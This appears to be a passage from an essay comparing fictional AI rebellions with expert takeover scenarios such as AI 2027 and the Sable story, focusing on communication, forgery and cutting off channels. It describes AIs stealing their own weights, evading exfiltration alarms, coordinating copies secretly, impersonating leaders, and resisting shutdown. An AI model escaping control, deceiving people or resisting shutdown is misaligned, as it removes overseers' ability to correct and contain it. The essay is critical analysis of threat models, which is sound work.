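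Mike also invents a leader, Adam Selene, and gives him a voice and later a face on video. Almost none of the colonists who follow Selene find out that he doesn't exist. Their revolution succeeds because Mike is sincere, but they can't check that, and a hostile computer could have offered them the same services.

### Channels that work because the plot needs them

A skeptic might say that fictional rebels have working radios only because a film about people who can't reach one another would be dull. If so, we would expect these stories to give little explanation of why the channels work, and the AI to fail to exploit obvious weaknesses.

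*Terminator Salvation* assumes that the resistance can communicate by radio. Connor broadcasts to fighters across the country, and Skynet doesn't stop him, even though three receivers would be enough to locate his transmitter and it has aircraft to hunt the fighters. At the climax, he asks them to disobey their commanders' order to attack. They agree because they recognize his voice, although the machines have been imitating voices since the first film.

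*Colossus* and *Dead Reckoning* are much weaker examples of stories that assume offline channels work. In *Colossus*, Forbin gets his private channel through a trick, and it doesn't save him. The Venice scene in *Dead Reckoning* works as drama because the earpiece is unsafe. Galactica's computers are unconnected for reasons the story explains, and this forces the crew to do slowly what other ships do at once.

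The charge is right about delivery, though. These writers are much more interested in false messages than in lost ones. An audience can enjoy hearing a familiar voice that it knows to be fake, but a courier who never arrives gives the actors nothing to do but wait. Viewers could conclude that an AI's main weapon is forgery and that a good code word would defeat it. The strike committees dealt well with forgery but had more trouble with blocking and delay, whereas Galactica's crew hardly ever have to wonder whether the other ships received an order.

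### Where the expert scenarios skip steps

Critics make the opposite complaint about the experts, that they simply assume the AI is powerful. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares offer vague theory, parables and the Sable story instead of evidence. In *More Was Possible*, Collier says their book is full of premises they don't fully explain.

Some of the steps that matter for communication are missing from these stories. *AI 2027* shows in detail how an AI wins over a company and then a government, but it covers the press only with the phrase "total capture of government and media". It doesn't explain what happened to the newspaper that published the memo. In SuperSummary's account, Sable steals its own weights by "one of several possible methods". Gwern chooses a method each time, but Clippy then needs a run of luck: an alarm fails to detect 50 terabytes leaving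 the company, a new cryptocurrency has a flaw worth hundreds of millions of dollars, one bug opens a billion devices, and an eccentric billionaire owns a poorly guarded supercomputer.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that only the ending is a prediction, much as a person can expect to lose to the chess program Stockfish without knowing any of the moves in advance. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they add that they chose to tell a slow, comprehensible version. They could have had Galvanic ask Sable to improve itself and gone straight to superintelligence.

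Leaving the method open can be reasonable. If an AI has three independent ways to escape, each with a 50 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 87.5 percent, which is better than a single method with an 80 percent chance. But somebody has to estimate those chances, and the methods may all fail for the same reason, such as an alert security team. The comparison with Stockfish also assumes that the AI is already far stronger than its opponents, so it doesn't apply to an AI of roughly human ability trying to take over a phone company, the case where couriers and code words would matter most.

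Some of what Gwern assumed in 2022 has since become more plausible. Clippy, the AI in Gwern's story, sorts the devices it captures by whether they can run a copy of it, and so does the experimental worm that Guan and colleagues built in 2026. But nobody has shown that one AI can keep control of anything like a billion devices.

The expert scenarios don't always favor the AI, either. *AI 2027* had five writers and drew on about 25 exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It says its plot would still make sense if its AI were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. In its more hopeful ending, Agent-4 accepts being shut down. Kokotajlo now calls this a flaw because he thinks a real AI would probably resist.

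Most of these scenarios assume that the AI's opposition stays quiet, splits or learns the truth too late. Criticizing them for assuming "total control" of communication therefore targets the wrong assumption. Clippy comes closest to controlling the networks, and even it can't stop people from switching them off. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers a question about pulling the plug by saying that a smart AI escapes before people know there is a problem. That may be true, but a story in which nobody sends a courier doesn't show that a courier would have failed.

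The experts assume free communication only for the AIs. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* objects that Karnofsky assumes millions of AI copies can work together. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable runs on 200,000 processors that share memories like a single mind. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that a video version replaced this with many separate copies, which is closer to present systems. Separate copies have to send one another messages, which people might read or block.

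In two of the scenarios, people try to cut off the AI's communications. In the AI Futures Project's story, Agent-4's maker locks the memory that its copies share so that they can't communicate secretly, but hackers have already taken a copy to China. Treaty inspectors have more success later, when they can stand next to the machines and cut the cables. The internet shutdown in Gwern's story fails because Clippy's billion devices have too many other ways to connect, and nobody knows where they all are.
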